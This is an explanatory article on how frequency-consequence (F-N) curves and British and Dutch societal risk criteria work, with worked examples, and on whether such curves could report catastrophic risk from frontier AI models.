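# Frequency-consequence curves and societal risk criteria as a way to report catastrophic risk from AI

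## How a frequency-consequence curve is built and read

A frequency-consequence curve, or F-N curve, is a graph with a number of deaths, N, on the horizontal axis and the number of events per year that kill N people or more on the vertical axis. Safety engineers draw these curves for chemical plants, dams, railways and nuclear reactors. Regulators in some countries, including Britain and the Netherlands, have compared the curves with limits on accidents that kill many people at once.

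Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, named the F-N diagram as one way to set a limit on the harm that the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models might cause. Whether a company that trains such models could draw a curve depends on what goes into one, which is easier to explain using a factory as an example.

### The two axes

An F-N curve plots the exceedance frequency F(N), which is the frequency of events that kill at least N people. If f(N) is the frequency of events that kill exactly N people, then F(N) is the sum of f(N), f(N+1), f(N+2) and so on, up to the largest accident possible. The curve can stay level or fall as N grows, but it can never rise, because every accident that kills at least 100 people also kills at least 99. The letter F causes some confusion because in probability theory it normally stands for the chance of a given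 number *or fewer*. TU Delft's *Risk Curve*, a chapter of an online engineering textbook, points out that an F-N curve plots the complement of that.

Both axes are usually logarithmic, meaning that each step along them multiplies the value by ten. In a typical example, the Hong Kong Environmental Protection Department's *FN Curves for OWTF 2 at Year 2017*, drawn for a waste treatment plant, covers 1 to 10,000 deaths on one axis and frequencies from one in a hundred to one in a billion per year on the other. Linear axes would squeeze almost all of that range against the edges of the chart.

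Consequences are usually measured in deaths, but the Paul Scherrer Institute's *Accident Risk Assessment* lists injuries, spilled material and economic losses as alternatives. Engineers who plot monetary losses call the result an F-D curve, with D for damage.

The vertical axis shows events per year, as Charles Sturt University's *Societal fatality risk levels* explains, and not a probability between 0 and 1. For common accidents the difference is plain. The Netherlands has some 650 traffic deaths a year, so a curve for Dutch roads would start in the hundreds, which no probability can do. For rare accidents the two numbers nearly coincide, and a short derivation shows why. Suppose that events arrive independently at a steady rate of F per year. Cut a period of t years into n short slices, each with a chance of about Ft/n of containing an event. The chance that every slice passes quietly is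 (1 - Ft/n) multiplied by itself n times, which approaches exp(-Ft) as the slices shrink. The probability of at least one event is therefore

p = 1 - exp(-Ft).

An event with a frequency of F per year has a probability p = 1 − e^(−Ft) of happening at least once in t years. When F is 0.01 and t is one year, p is 0.00995, so treating the frequency as a probability gives an error of half a percent. At a frequency of 0.1 the probability is 0.095, but at a frequency of 1 it is only 0.63, and the approximation no longer works. It also becomes inaccurate over long periods. An event with a frequency of 0.01 a year has a 26 percent chance of happening within 30 years, where multiplying frequency by time gives 30 percent, and a 63 percent chance within a century. The formula itself doesn't hold if the rate changes over time or if one accident makes the next more likely.

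### A curve from three accidents

In an imaginary plant, only three kinds of accident are possible. The first kills 1 person and has a frequency of 0.01 a year, or once a century on average. The second kills 20 people and has a frequency of 0.001 a year, or once in 1,000 years. The third kills 500 people and has a frequency of 0.00001 a year, or once in 100,000 years.

The curve is simplest to build from the right. No accident kills more than 500 people, so F(N) is zero for N above 500. For N from 21 to 500, only the largest accident counts, and F(N) is 0.00001. For N from 2 to 20, the second accident also counts, which raises F(N) to 0.00101. At N = 1, all three accidents count.

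| N | Accidents that kill at least N people | F(N) per year | Values of N in the range | F(N) summed over the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All three | 0.01101 | 1 | 0.01101 |
| 2 to 20 | The 20-death and 500-death accidents | 0.00101 | 19 | 0.01919 |
| 21 to 500 | The 500-death accident | 0.00001 | 480 | 0.00480 |
| Over 500 | None | 0 | | 0 |
| **Total** | | | | **0.03500** |

The resulting curve descends in steps. At N = 10 it reads 0.00101, or about once in 990 years, even though no accident at this plant kills exactly ten people, because the curve gives the frequency of accidents that kill ten or more. It stays flat across sizes at which no accident occurs and drops just after each size at which one does. The height of each drop is the frequency of that accident. Just after 20, for example, the curve falls from 0.00101 to 0.00001, so the accident that kills 20 people has a frequency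 of 0.001 per year.

Expected fatalities are the average number of deaths per year, found by multiplying each accident's deaths by its frequency and adding the results. Here, (1 × 0.01) + (20 × 0.001) + (500 × 0.00001) = 0.035 deaths a year, or about one death every 29 years. Engineers also call this potential loss of life, and the Hong Kong chart shows it beside each curve. For the waste plant it was 6.42 deaths per million years without certain proposed developments and 8.48 with them.

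The last column of the table reaches the same 0.035 by another road, and this is no accident of the numbers chosen. Adding F(N) over every N from 1 upward always gives expected fatalities. The 20-death accident contributes its 0.001 to F(1), to F(2), and so on up to F(20). That is twenty times in all, once for each person it kills, so the sum picks up 20 × 0.001. Every other accident goes in the same way:

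F(1) + F(2) + F(3) + ... = 1 × f(1) + 2 × f(2) + 3 × f(3) + ...

TU Delft expresses this as a geometric rule that the area under the curve equals the expected value. The rule holds only on linear axes, and readers can badly misjudge the expected value if they apply it by eye to logarithmic ones. For the imaginary plant, the part of the curve from 21 to 500 deaths takes up about half the printed width but accounts for about a seventh of the expected deaths.

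According to the Paul Scherrer Institute, an analyst can get the frequencies from the historical record or from a full probabilistic assessment that works out how a plant might fail. *Transport fatal accidents and FN-curves*, a research report for the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's regulator of industrial safety, used records of rail, road and air accidents from 1967 to 2001. Such records have little or no data on the rarest accidents. The lowest step of the staircase above could only come from a model, because nobody has observed one plant for 100,000 years.

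### Individual risk and societal risk

Individual risk is the yearly probability that the hazard kills one particular person, or a person at a given place. TU Delft's *Safety Standards* gives the formula for a single accident as the probability of the accident multiplied by the probability of death if it happens. Suppose the resident of the house nearest the plant would have a 1 in 10 chance of dying in the 20-death accident and a 1 in 2 chance in the 500-death one. Her individual risk is then 0.0001 plus 0.000005, or about 1 in 9,500 a year.

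If a builder puts up a housing estate around her, her own risk stays the same. But an accident that would have killed 20 people might now kill 200, so the curve moves to the right. The change is in societal risk, which is the risk of events that kill many people at once, described by the whole relation between frequency and number of deaths. Dutch texts call it group risk.

TU Delft makes a similar point with a car that has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of causing a death through a technical fault. A thousand such cars would cause an average of one death per century. Ten million would cause an average of 100 deaths a year, and the public may well object, even though no individual driver is worse off. The example is slightly imperfect because those deaths would mostly happen one at a time, so an F-N curve for the car would be very high at N = 1 and close to zero at larger values of N.

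HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992), written for the general public, observed that people take a single accident more seriously than a large number of separate accidental deaths with a similar total toll. It attributed this partly to the other effects of large accidents. Chernobyl disrupted a region, caused the loss of a power station and spread fear across borders, and large accidents raise questions about who was responsible. HSE classed the damage as human, monetary or political. An F-N curve usually covers only deaths, so it leaves out most of the reasons HSE gave for caring about societal risk.

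### Limit lines and the three regions

The staircase for the imaginary plant is a description. It may be accurate or inaccurate, but nothing in it settles whether the plant is safe enough. For that a regulator needs a criterion, and the usual one is a limit line that the curve should not cross:

F(N) = C / N^a.

On logarithmic axes this is a straight line. The constant C is the frequency allowed at N = 1, which sets the line's height, and the exponent a is its slope. With a slope of 1, events with ten times as many deaths must be ten times rarer, and TU Delft calls such a line risk neutral. With a slope of 2, they must be a hundred times rarer, and the line is risk averse. Some criteria also cut the line off at a certain frequency or number of deaths.

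The choice of slope can determine whether the plant meets the criterion. Here is the imaginary plant compared with two invented lines, both with C = 0.1. We only need to check the right-hand end of each flat stretch of the curve, because the line keeps falling while the curve stays level.

| N | The plant's F(N) | Limit with slope 1 | Limit with slope 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01101 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
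| 20 | 0.00101 | 0.005 | 0.00025 |
| 500 | 0.00001 | 0.0002 | 0.0000004 |

The same plant falls well within the limit set by the first line but exceeds the second fourfold at 20 deaths and 25-fold at 500. Engineers can dispute the curve with evidence about valves and wind directions, but the line expresses how much risk a society will tolerate, and HSE wrote in the tolerability document that such judgements are not for experts alone. The choice of line is still unsettled. The Dutch line for hazardous plants has a slope of 2, while British regulators have worked with a slope of 1.

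A description of risk can end up being used as a criterion. TU Delft recounts how a project team had to convince a regulator that petrochemical tanks on soft ground in Tokyo Bay were safe enough in an earthquake. The team plotted the site's estimated risk beside that of other engineering works around the world. The comparison became famous among civil engineers, and people have since used it to approve other projects. That use assumes that society accepts the risk of whatever it has already built, which the graph alone cannot show.

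British practice draws two boundaries instead of one. Above the upper boundary a risk is intolerable, and the operator must reduce it or stop. Below the lower boundary it is broadly acceptable, and the regulator need not ask for more. Between the two, a risk is tolerable only if the operator has made it "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The scheme goes back to 1986, when Sir Frank Layfield, who headed the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk. HSE responded with the tolerability document. HSE deliberately distinguished tolerating a risk from accepting it more or less as it is. Tolerating a risk means living with it for the sake of some benefit, while keeping it under review and reducing it where possible.

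In law, "reasonably practicable" means that the operator must pay for a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk, so the test favours safety. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major chemical sites and since withdrawn, valued the prevention of one death at about £1.65 million in 2008 and mentioned a suggested ceiling of ten for the ratio of cost to benefit.

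Suppose a device would rule out the 500-death accident at the imaginary plant. It would save 0.005 expected deaths a year, or 0.15 over 30 years, worth about £250,000 if one counts only lives and ignores discounting. The operator would have to spend up to that amount if costs and benefits were weighed equally, and up to about £2.5 million at a cost-to-benefit ratio of ten. The ratio should rise as a risk nears the intolerable region, but according to the guidance, nobody had settled how fast.

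Two limit lines divide an F-N diagram into the same three regions. The guidance assumed the lines were two orders of magnitude apart, so if the slope-1 line above is the upper boundary, the lower one has C at 0.001. The plant's curve lies in the middle region from 1 to 20 deaths and again from just over 100 to 500, so the ALARP duty applies. Between 21 and 99 deaths, where only the 500-death accident contributes to the frequency, the curve falls below the lower line into the broadly acceptable region. The Hong Kong chart has the same layout, with regions marked "unacceptable", "ALARP" and "acceptable". The framework is still in force in Britain. HSE (2025) was revising its ALARP guidelines for inspectors but said it did not intend to change the framework's principles.

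### From reactors to chemical plants

Nuclear engineers began considering the frequency and consequences of accidents together because their earlier methods had worked poorly. In 1957 an American study estimated that a bad reactor accident could kill 3,400 people, but it had little more than a poll of experts to indicate how likely that was. Regulators judged designs by whether they could withstand a few chosen accidents, a choice the British nuclear expert F. R. Farmer found arbitrary. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) recounts that Farmer proposed in 1967 to examine "a spectrum of events with associated probabilities and associated consequences", and drew a limit curve to guide the design and siting of reactors. He made the curve stricter for large accidents because he believed the public minded one large accident more than many small ones.

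Farmer's graph differed from a modern F-N curve in two ways. First, its horizontal axis measured releases of iodine-131, a radioactive isotope, rather than deaths. Beattie (1975) therefore called it a "release frequency limit line", and used it to calculate the highest risk that any one member of the public would run. Second, the line was not cumulative. Munera and Yadigaroglu (1986) showed that it is a probability density, which describes releases of about a given size rather than releases of that size or larger. The area under it is proportional to probability, whereas the area under a cumulative curve is generally proportional to expected value. Laying a modern F-N curve over Farmer's line would therefore compare two different quantities.

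Chemical plants followed in the 1970s. In the Netherlands, a 1975 proposal to let tankers of liquefied natural gas into Rotterdam harbour prompted talk of explosions as powerful as an atomic bomb. *Introduction of the concept of risk within safety science in The Netherlands* says this talk created the demand to quantify the danger. Dutch analysts borrowed from the nuclear industry, including the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975, but they also had a Dutch precedent. After the flood of 1953, which killed more than 1,800 people, engineers had begun to set the height of dikes by the yearly probability that the water would reach the top, which is in effect an exceedance frequency. By the early 1980s, consultants had produced quantified studies of the industrial areas at Rijnmond, around Rotterdam, and Canvey Island in England.

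### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds for AI

AI developers have mostly used capability thresholds instead. A capability threshold is a level of model ability, such as being able to give useful instructions for acquiring a biological weapon, at which the developer commits to extra safeguards. It does not include a probability of harm. When Koessler and colleagues surveyed the field in 2024, three companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) had published policies based on such thresholds. OpenAI called its levels "risk thresholds", but Koessler and colleagues classed them as capability thresholds because they described what a model could do.

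A risk threshold, in the strict sense, is a limit stated as a likelihood and severity of harm. It can be a single pair of values or a series of pairs. A limit line on an F-N diagram is a series, with one permitted frequency for each number of deaths. Koessler and colleagues found that regulators who set limits on deaths use a series much more often than a single pair. Risk thresholds are appealing for AI because they would put cyberattacks and biological weapons under one measure, whereas capability thresholds for the two might permit quite different amounts of risk without anyone noticing.

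Koessler and colleagues nonetheless advised companies to base their decisions mainly on capability thresholds for now, and to use risk thresholds to help set those capability thresholds. Capabilities are easier to test than risks are to estimate, and they judged existing estimates of AI risk to be highly unreliable. They also noted that a company that must keep its risk estimate under a limit has a reason to estimate low.

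## What a single expected-fatalities figure leaves out

A developer with a risk estimate it was willing to defend could publish it most simply as one number, the expected fatalities per year. Some recent proposals for AI take this form. For example, *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026), a design for monitoring AI systems in use, defines risk as the expected magnitude of harm.

Expected fatalities can be added across hazards even when the hazards are connected, as Srivastava points out in *R-BED* (2026), a framework for deciding whether to deploy an AI system. They can also be used directly in a cost-benefit calculation like the one for ALARP. But very different hazards can have the same expected fatalities.

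### Two activities with the same average

One hypothetical activity kills 8 people once a century. Another has a 1 in 100 billion chance each year of killing 8 billion people, roughly everyone alive. Both have the same expected fatalities, 0.08 a year.

The F-N curve for the first activity is a flat line at 0.01 that runs from N = 1 to N = 8 and then drops to zero. The curve for the second is also flat, but it is a billion times lower and runs to N = 8 billion. On linear axes, the region under the first curve is a tall, narrow rectangle and the region under the second is an extremely long, thin one, but both have an area of 0.08.

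A regulator can see from the first curve that accidents will happen and roughly how large they will be, so she can plan for eight casualties. If she licenses 100 such sites, she should see about one accident a year and will find out fairly soon if the estimate is badly wrong. The second activity has a one in a billion chance of causing an accident within a century. If its true frequency were a thousand times higher, expected fatalities would be 80 a year instead of 0.08, but the accident record would almost certainly look the same. The regulator can therefore check this estimate only by examining the reasoning behind it. This difference between the two activities remains even if she gives every death equal weight, whatever the size of the accident.

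Also reporting the standard deviation, which measures the spread around the average, would distinguish the two activities, since it is about 0.8 deaths a year for the first and 25,000 for the second. TU Delft makes the same point with a less extreme pair. One system has a 1 in 100 chance each year of killing one person, and the other has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing 100 people.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, notes that for the same expected loss, an insurer must hold much more capital if losses vary more. The proposal therefore requires at least one severe but plausible scenario for every high-consequence harm, even if the expected loss is low. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that the mean does not summarise what matters when losses have a long tail.

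### How the average depends on the largest accident

Most hazards can cause accidents of many sizes. A common model for them is a power law, F(N) = C/N^a, which has the same form as a limit line but here describes the hazard itself. C is now the frequency of accidents that kill anyone at all, and a is again the slope. The model also needs a largest possible accident, M, beyond which F(N) is zero. Since expected fatalities are the sum of F(N) over every N, they equal

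C × (1 + 1/2^a + 1/3^a + ... + 1/M^a).

| Slope a | Expected fatalities if M = 1,000 | If M = 1 million | If M = 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.64C | 1.64C | 1.64C |
| 1 | 7.5C | 14C | 23C |
| 0.5 | 62C | 2,000C | 179,000C |

With a slope of 2, the sum levels off near 1.64, so M hardly matters. With a slope of 1, the sum grows with the logarithm of M, and each tenfold increase in M adds about 2.3C to expected fatalities. With a slope of 0.5, the sum grows as roughly twice the square root of M. At this slope, raising M from 1,000 to 8 billion multiplies expected fatalities by about 2,900, even though the curve up to 1,000 deaths is unchanged.

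When M is 8 billion, the slope also determines how much of the average comes from accidents that kill at least a million people. Their share is about one part in a million for a slope of 2, 43 percent for a slope of 1, and more than 99 percent for a slope of 0.5.

Expected fatalities also depend on how the curve ends. If it stops abruptly at M, the final drop represents an accident that kills exactly M people, and with a slope of 0.5, that accident accounts for half of the expected fatalities. If the curve tapers to zero at M instead, expected fatalities fall to about 89,000C. The two curves would look different only near the right-hand edge of the chart, where nobody has any data.

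When the curve is flat, the average reflects the tail, but a reader who sees only the average cannot tell. For example, a hazard with a slope of 0.5, M at 8 billion and C at 0.001 has expected fatalities of 179 a year, the same as a hazard that kills 179 people every year. The F-N curve would at least show the reader the cut-off, M, that the analyst assumed.

The average also doesn't show how often middle-sized disasters happen. In the same example, accidents that kill 1,000 people or more occur about once in 32,000 years. If a second hazard killed 1,000 people once a century, disasters of at least that size would become more than 300 times as frequent, but expected fatalities would rise only from 179 to 189 a year.

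### Fitted slopes for wars, epidemics and terrorist attacks

How much this matters in practice depends on the slopes of F-N curves for real hazards, especially whether they are steeper than 1. Many hazards have heavy tails, meaning that the frequency of large events falls more slowly with size than it would on an exponential curve. Statisticians usually report an exponent for the frequency of events of about a given size. Subtracting 1 from that exponent gives the slope of the F-N curve, because F(N) includes all events of size N or larger.

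The F-N slope for wars is well below 1. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, analysed 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. Among the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, the fitted exponent was 1.53, which gives an F-N slope of 0.53. The median war in these data had 7,900 battle deaths and the Second World War had 16.6 million, according to *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025).

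With such a flat curve, an average over a quiet period can be far too low. Clauset simulated histories in which the risk of war never changed, and most contained a stretch at least as peaceful as the years from 1940 to 2003. The same model gives a 43 percent chance of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War in any given century.

It is unclear whether the average death toll of epidemics settles as more are recorded. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, collected 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed at least 1,000 people. Their fit to the largest ones corresponds to a slope of about 0.62, for which the mean is infinite unless the death toll is capped. Capping it at the world population gave a mean of 7 million deaths per epidemic, compared with 4.9 million from averaging the record directly.

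Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, reanalysed the same 72 epidemics. The data were compatible with a power law with a slope of 0.34, but also with a log-normal curve, which bends downward on logarithmic axes and has a finite mean. Simulated log-normal epidemics looked just like the real ones. Corral also doubted the record, which contains only one epidemic between 735 and 1485, the Black Death.

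The log-normal distribution has a finite mean, but someone still has to choose a cut-off for the number of deaths. With Corral's fitted values, the mean is about 26 million deaths per epidemic, and more than half of that comes from epidemics that would kill more people than exist.

Terrorism has a steeper curve. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007), in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, found that small and large attacks follow a single distribution, contrary to the usual view that the largest ones are outliers. Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, analyzed 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007. For attacks that killed at least 10 people, the F-N slope was about 1.4, which is steep enough that the average number of deaths per attack converges as more attacks are counted.

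The probability of the largest attacks was still uncertain. Clauset and Woodard removed the attack on New York of 11 September 2001 from the data and estimated how likely an attack of that size had been over the whole period. They got 11 percent with a log-normal tail, 19 percent with a stretched exponential, and 30 to 35 percent with a power law. The data could not rule out any of the three.

Evidence is mixed on whether the distribution of deaths from natural disasters has a finite mean, which requires a slope above 1. *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* (2016) reports exponents equivalent to slopes of 0.51 for earthquakes and 0.65 for storms. *Predicting hazards of climate extremes* (2025), which used daily counts of disaster deaths, also found a heavy tail, but with a finite mean.

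Researchers in this field may disagree partly because they count different things as one event. *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict* (2019) gives exponents of 1.5 to 1.7 for whole wars but around 2.5 for the separate attacks within a war. On an F-N curve, the slope is therefore 0.5 to 0.7 if each war is an event and 1.5 if each attack is. An average looks much more reliable for attacks than for wars, but the deaths are the same. The instability now comes from the number of attacks in each war, which the curve for attacks does not show.

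### Would harm from AI have a heavy tail?

AI has no comparable record of deaths, so the case for a heavy tail rests mainly on theory. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, uses catastrophe theory, the mathematics of systems that change suddenly when conditions change gradually. In this model, an AI system's state depends on a control parameter, such as the computing power used in training or the intensity of attacks on the system. While the parameter is below a threshold, the system settles into a safe state with zero loss. Because the parameter fluctuates at random, it may cross the threshold, and then the safe state disappears and the system jumps to a distant one with a large loss.

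Perrier concludes that the probability of a very large loss becomes almost equal to the probability of crossing the threshold, and that losses have a tail resembling a power law.

These conclusions rest on assumptions that do not fit together well. The first requires that even slightly crossing the threshold lead to practically unlimited damage. For the second, Perrier assumes that damage grows as a power of the distance past the threshold, so a very large loss requires the parameter to go very far past it. The tail of the losses then depends on the tail of the parameter, and if the parameter has a maximum, the loss does too.

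In the paper's main example, the system's displacement grows with the square root of the distance past the threshold. If the loss is proportional to the displacement, its F-N slope is twice the parameter's, so the jump makes the tail thinner. The losses follow a power law only if the parameter already does. Perrier shows how AI harm could have a heavy tail, but presents no data on what the parameter is or how it varies, and so gives little reason to think that AI harm does have one.

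In a companion paper, *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025), Perrier adds the heavy tail manually. In the paper's example, AI-driven robots replace older ones in a warehouse. Experts choose a small probability of extreme failure and how heavy its tail should be, then adjust both as incidents accumulate.

*ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) measured the severity of a much milder kind of harm, factual errors by language models. It put 10,000 questions to 21 models and graded each answer from 0 (correct) to 4 (a confident fabrication). DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B were both wrong 58.6 percent of the time, but a larger share of DeepSeek's errors were near the severe end of the scale. Equal error rates can therefore hide differences in severity, as equal expected-fatalities figures can, although a scale that stops at 4 provides no evidence about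 mass deaths.

Wang also tried to predict the number of severe errors on hard questions from the errors on easy ones. The prediction came within a factor of 1.5 for only 4 of the 21 models and was too low for the other 17. Extending a curve from small AI incidents to large ones could likewise underestimate how often large ones occur.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes a trend in which incidents seem to be getting rarer for a given amount of AI use, while the largest losses per incident seem to be growing. If the two changes cancelled out, expected losses would stay the same and an average would not show the trend. An F-N curve for a fixed amount of use would show it, by falling on the left and extending further to the right.

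### Who dies, when, and what happens afterwards

An F-N curve also leaves out a good deal, including who dies. Suppose an accident kills 20 people once in 1,000 years. If the victims always come from the same village of 200, each villager has an individual risk of 1 in 10,000 a year. If they could be anyone in a country of 17 million, the individual risk is about 1 in 850 million a year. The curve is the same in both cases. TU Delft treats individual risk as a matter of fairness and societal risk as a matter of total effect, which is why Dutch policy uses both.

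The curve also doesn't show when the deaths will occur. Frequency per year is an average over some period, and the rate may change within it. Worldwide, deadly terrorist attacks rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, largely because of the conflicts in Iraq and Afghanistan. When Clauset and Woodard forecast the chance of another attack on the scale of 11 September between 2012 and 2021, their estimates ranged from 4 to 94 percent, depending on which model they used for the tail of the distribution and how many attacks they assumed per year.

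Links between events are harder to handle, because they affect how the analyst draws the curve. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) starts from a simple insurance model of catastrophic AI losses, in which events arrive independently at a constant rate and their sizes are unrelated. This may describe AI poorly, since many users can depend on the same model. For example, a faulty update to a medical AI system might, once a century, cause 100 accidents in a single week, each of which kills 10 people. An analyst who counts the accidents separately will draw a curve at one event per year that ends at N = 10, as if one unrelated accident happened every year. An analyst who counts the week as one event will draw a curve at 0.01 events per year that extends to N = 1,000, even though expected fatalities are 10 a year in both cases.

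Finally, the curve counts only deaths. Srivastava's framework calls for a written record of each serious consequence, separate from any financial estimate, that covers who is affected, how long the harm lasts and whether it can be reversed. Such a record would matter most at the far right of the chart, where death tolls are highest. If each factor of ten takes up two centimetres, 7.9 billion deaths and 8 billion deaths are about a tenth of a millimetre apart. In a world of 8 billion people, that gap is the difference between 100 million survivors who might rebuild and human extinction.

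## The British limits on accidents that kill many people

British regulators wrote their limits for much smaller disasters, such as a gas cloud drifting from a refinery into the adjacent town. Their best-known figure, 50 deaths at a frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year, comes from a decision about one place.

### Canvey Island and the first line

Canvey Island, on the Thames, had a cluster of industrial installations with people living around them. HSE studied the danger in two reports, in 1978 and 1981, which led to safety improvements. In the tolerability document, HSE put the remaining chance of a major accident capable of causing more than 1,500 casualties at about 1 in 5,000 a year. According to *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), HSE's general account of how it makes decisions, Parliament discussed the reports and ministers judged the reduced risk to be just tolerable. The limit therefore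 began as a political judgement that ministers made about an existing site after seeing the estimates.

HSE used that judgement as a yardstick for nuclear power. It also looked at the Thames Barrier, whose specification required the chance of a freak tide overtopping it to be less than 1 in 1,000 a year. HSE deduced from these "rough comparisons" that where society has little choice about a major risk, it wants the chance to be below 1 in 1,000 a year and, if possible, below 1 in 5,000. HSE thought society might reasonably demand a lower risk where it has more choice, as it does with nuclear power.

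In 1991 the Advisory Committee on Dangerous Substances was studying the transport of dangerous goods by road, rail and sea, and needed a benchmark for ports and routes across the country. It took an upper limit for any local community from the second Canvey report: 1 in 5,000 a year for 500 deaths. It drew a line through that point on an F-N diagram with a slope of 1, which made no allowance for special aversion to large accidents. Since 500 × 1/5,000 is 0.1, the formula for this line is F(N) = 0.1/N. A parallel line a thousand times lower marked the risks the committee considered negligible.

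A limit for one community does not show how much risk a whole country should bear, so the committee multiplied Canvey's risk per tonne of dangerous substances by the tonnage handled in all British ports to get a "national scrutiny level". A national risk at that level would be no worse per tonne than the risk ministers had tolerated at Canvey, but the committee could not decide whether the total would be intolerable.

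HSE acknowledged that this involved "reading across" from one hazard to another, and that the links with Canvey were rather tenuous for road and rail. It defended the approach by arguing that the hazards were similar and that the Canvey work had been through public inquiries and parliamentary debate.

### The 2001 criterion

*Reducing risks, protecting people* sets out the current criterion, which applies to a single major industrial activity. An accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 a year. A single activity can be all the chemical plants and storage facilities that one company runs on one site, a cross-country pipeline, or a railway line that carries dangerous goods.

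HSE traced this criterion to Canvey too, and noted that the advisory committee had endorsed the limit. But the 2001 criterion is ten times stricter than the committee's line, which allows accidents with 50 or more deaths once in 500 years. HSE did not explain the change when it set out the figure. It may have chosen a stricter limit because it meant the criterion particularly for hazards that society has some choice about accepting, and it had earlier suggested that people might demand a lower risk from these. Yet its example of such a hazard, a chemical site that continues to operate next to a housing estate, fits Canvey fairly well.

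HSE described its numerical criteria as guidelines to be read with common sense, and said that some were under review. It also warned that its criterion for accidents that kill many people applied directly only to major industrial installations, and might not be valid for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. Applying it to AI goes well beyond what HSE claimed for it.

The criterion is a single point, so it sets no limit for accidents that kill 10 people or 1,000. HSE referred readers to other work for ways of extrapolating it. In its later guidance for inspectors of chemical sites, HSE assumed that the point lay on a line with a slope of 1. The constant C is then 50 × 1/5,000, or 0.01, and the line is

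F(N) = 0.01/N.

HSE set the lower boundary at a hundredth of the upper limit, or F(N) = 0.0001/N. This is the same line the committee had called negligible in 1991. The upper limit, however, had become ten times stricter.

| Deaths, N | 1991 upper line, 0.1/N | Line through the 2001 point, 0.01/N | Lower line, 0.0001/N | Slope of 2 through the 2001 point, 0.5/N² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 200 |
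| 50 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 20,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 2 million |

The last column shows how much the limits depend on the assumed slope. A line through the same point with the Dutch slope of 2 would allow accidents with 10 or more deaths five times as often as the assumed slope does, but accidents with 1,000 or more deaths only a twentieth as often.

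The evidence HSE later collected gives some support to the flatter line. *Recent developments in the use of societal risk assessment* (O'Donnell, 2009), an account of HSE's own work programme, cites a literature review that found little evidence of public aversion to multiple deaths as such. People were affected more by dread of certain kinds of accident, whether they could blame a company or the government, and whether the accident seemed to be a sign of worse to come. This seems to conflict with HSE's earlier observation that people take one large accident more seriously than many small ones, although both could be true if large accidents tend to have those other features. A second review concluded that regulators should leave aversion to multiple deaths out of the numerical estimate and consider it, if at all, when making the decision.

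### The limits on individual risk

HSE set upper limits on an individual's risk of death of 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public exposed to a risk for the sake of society at large. It regards a risk below 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable for either group.

HSE based the figure for workers on observed risks. It found that about 1 in 1,000 was the highest risk that any substantial group of British workers ordinarily accepted, and that only fishermen and some small groups, such as divers and helicopter pilots, faced a higher risk. It then set the limit for the public ten times lower, which happened to be close to the average risk of dying in a traffic accident.

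HSE conceded that the individual limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the death rate in construction was about 1 in 21,000 a year, and even in mining and quarrying it was about 1 in 15,000. The societal criterion can rule out activities that the individual limits would allow. Suppose 1,000 people live around a site and are equally exposed to an accident that would kill 50 of them and has a frequency of 1 in 1,000 a year. Each resident's individual risk is 1 in 20,000 a year, half the public limit, but the accident is five times as frequent as the 2001 criterion permits.

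### The criterion at chemical sites

The criterion matters most under the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations (COMAH), which cover sites that hold large quantities of dangerous substances. Operators of the more hazardous "top tier" sites must send the regulator a safety report that describes the possible major accidents, how likely they are, how far their effects would reach and how they would harm people.

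HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports*, a note for the staff who assess these documents, distinguishes the extent of an accident from its severity. Two identical plants have accidents of the same extent, but severity is greater at the plant with more people around it. Operators can give severity in several forms:

- the number of deaths, serious injuries and hospital admissions in each of a representative set of accidents
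- a band for each accident, such as 20 to 100 or 100 to 500 people at risk of death
- maps of how far the effects would reach, with estimates of how many people are there and who they are

HSE warned its assessors that operators are tempted to pick the lower band when an estimate spans two. An operator who expects 50 to 150 deaths, for example, might choose the band from 20 to 100. Whichever form the operator uses, the report must include very unlikely accidents that would kill many people. HSE also told assessors to treat the numbers as indicative, since the models behind them are uncertain, and to ask whether different assumptions would change the operator's conclusions about safety measures.

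Many operators were reluctant to supply casualty numbers because safety reports go on a public register. HSE replied that it needed the numbers to judge whether safety measures were sufficient, and that local authorities needed them to plan for emergencies. Its solicitors confirmed that the requirement was legally correct and enforceable.

The number of people an accident could kill also affects how much an operator must spend on safety. HSE says every judgement of gross disproportion should take account of the possibility of "large numbers of people being killed in one go". A measure that would be too expensive at an isolated plant may therefore be compulsory at a plant beside a town, even if it would save the same expected number of lives at each. HSE also allowed its assessment teams to demand a higher ratio of cost to benefit where hospitals, or many children or elderly people, were nearby.

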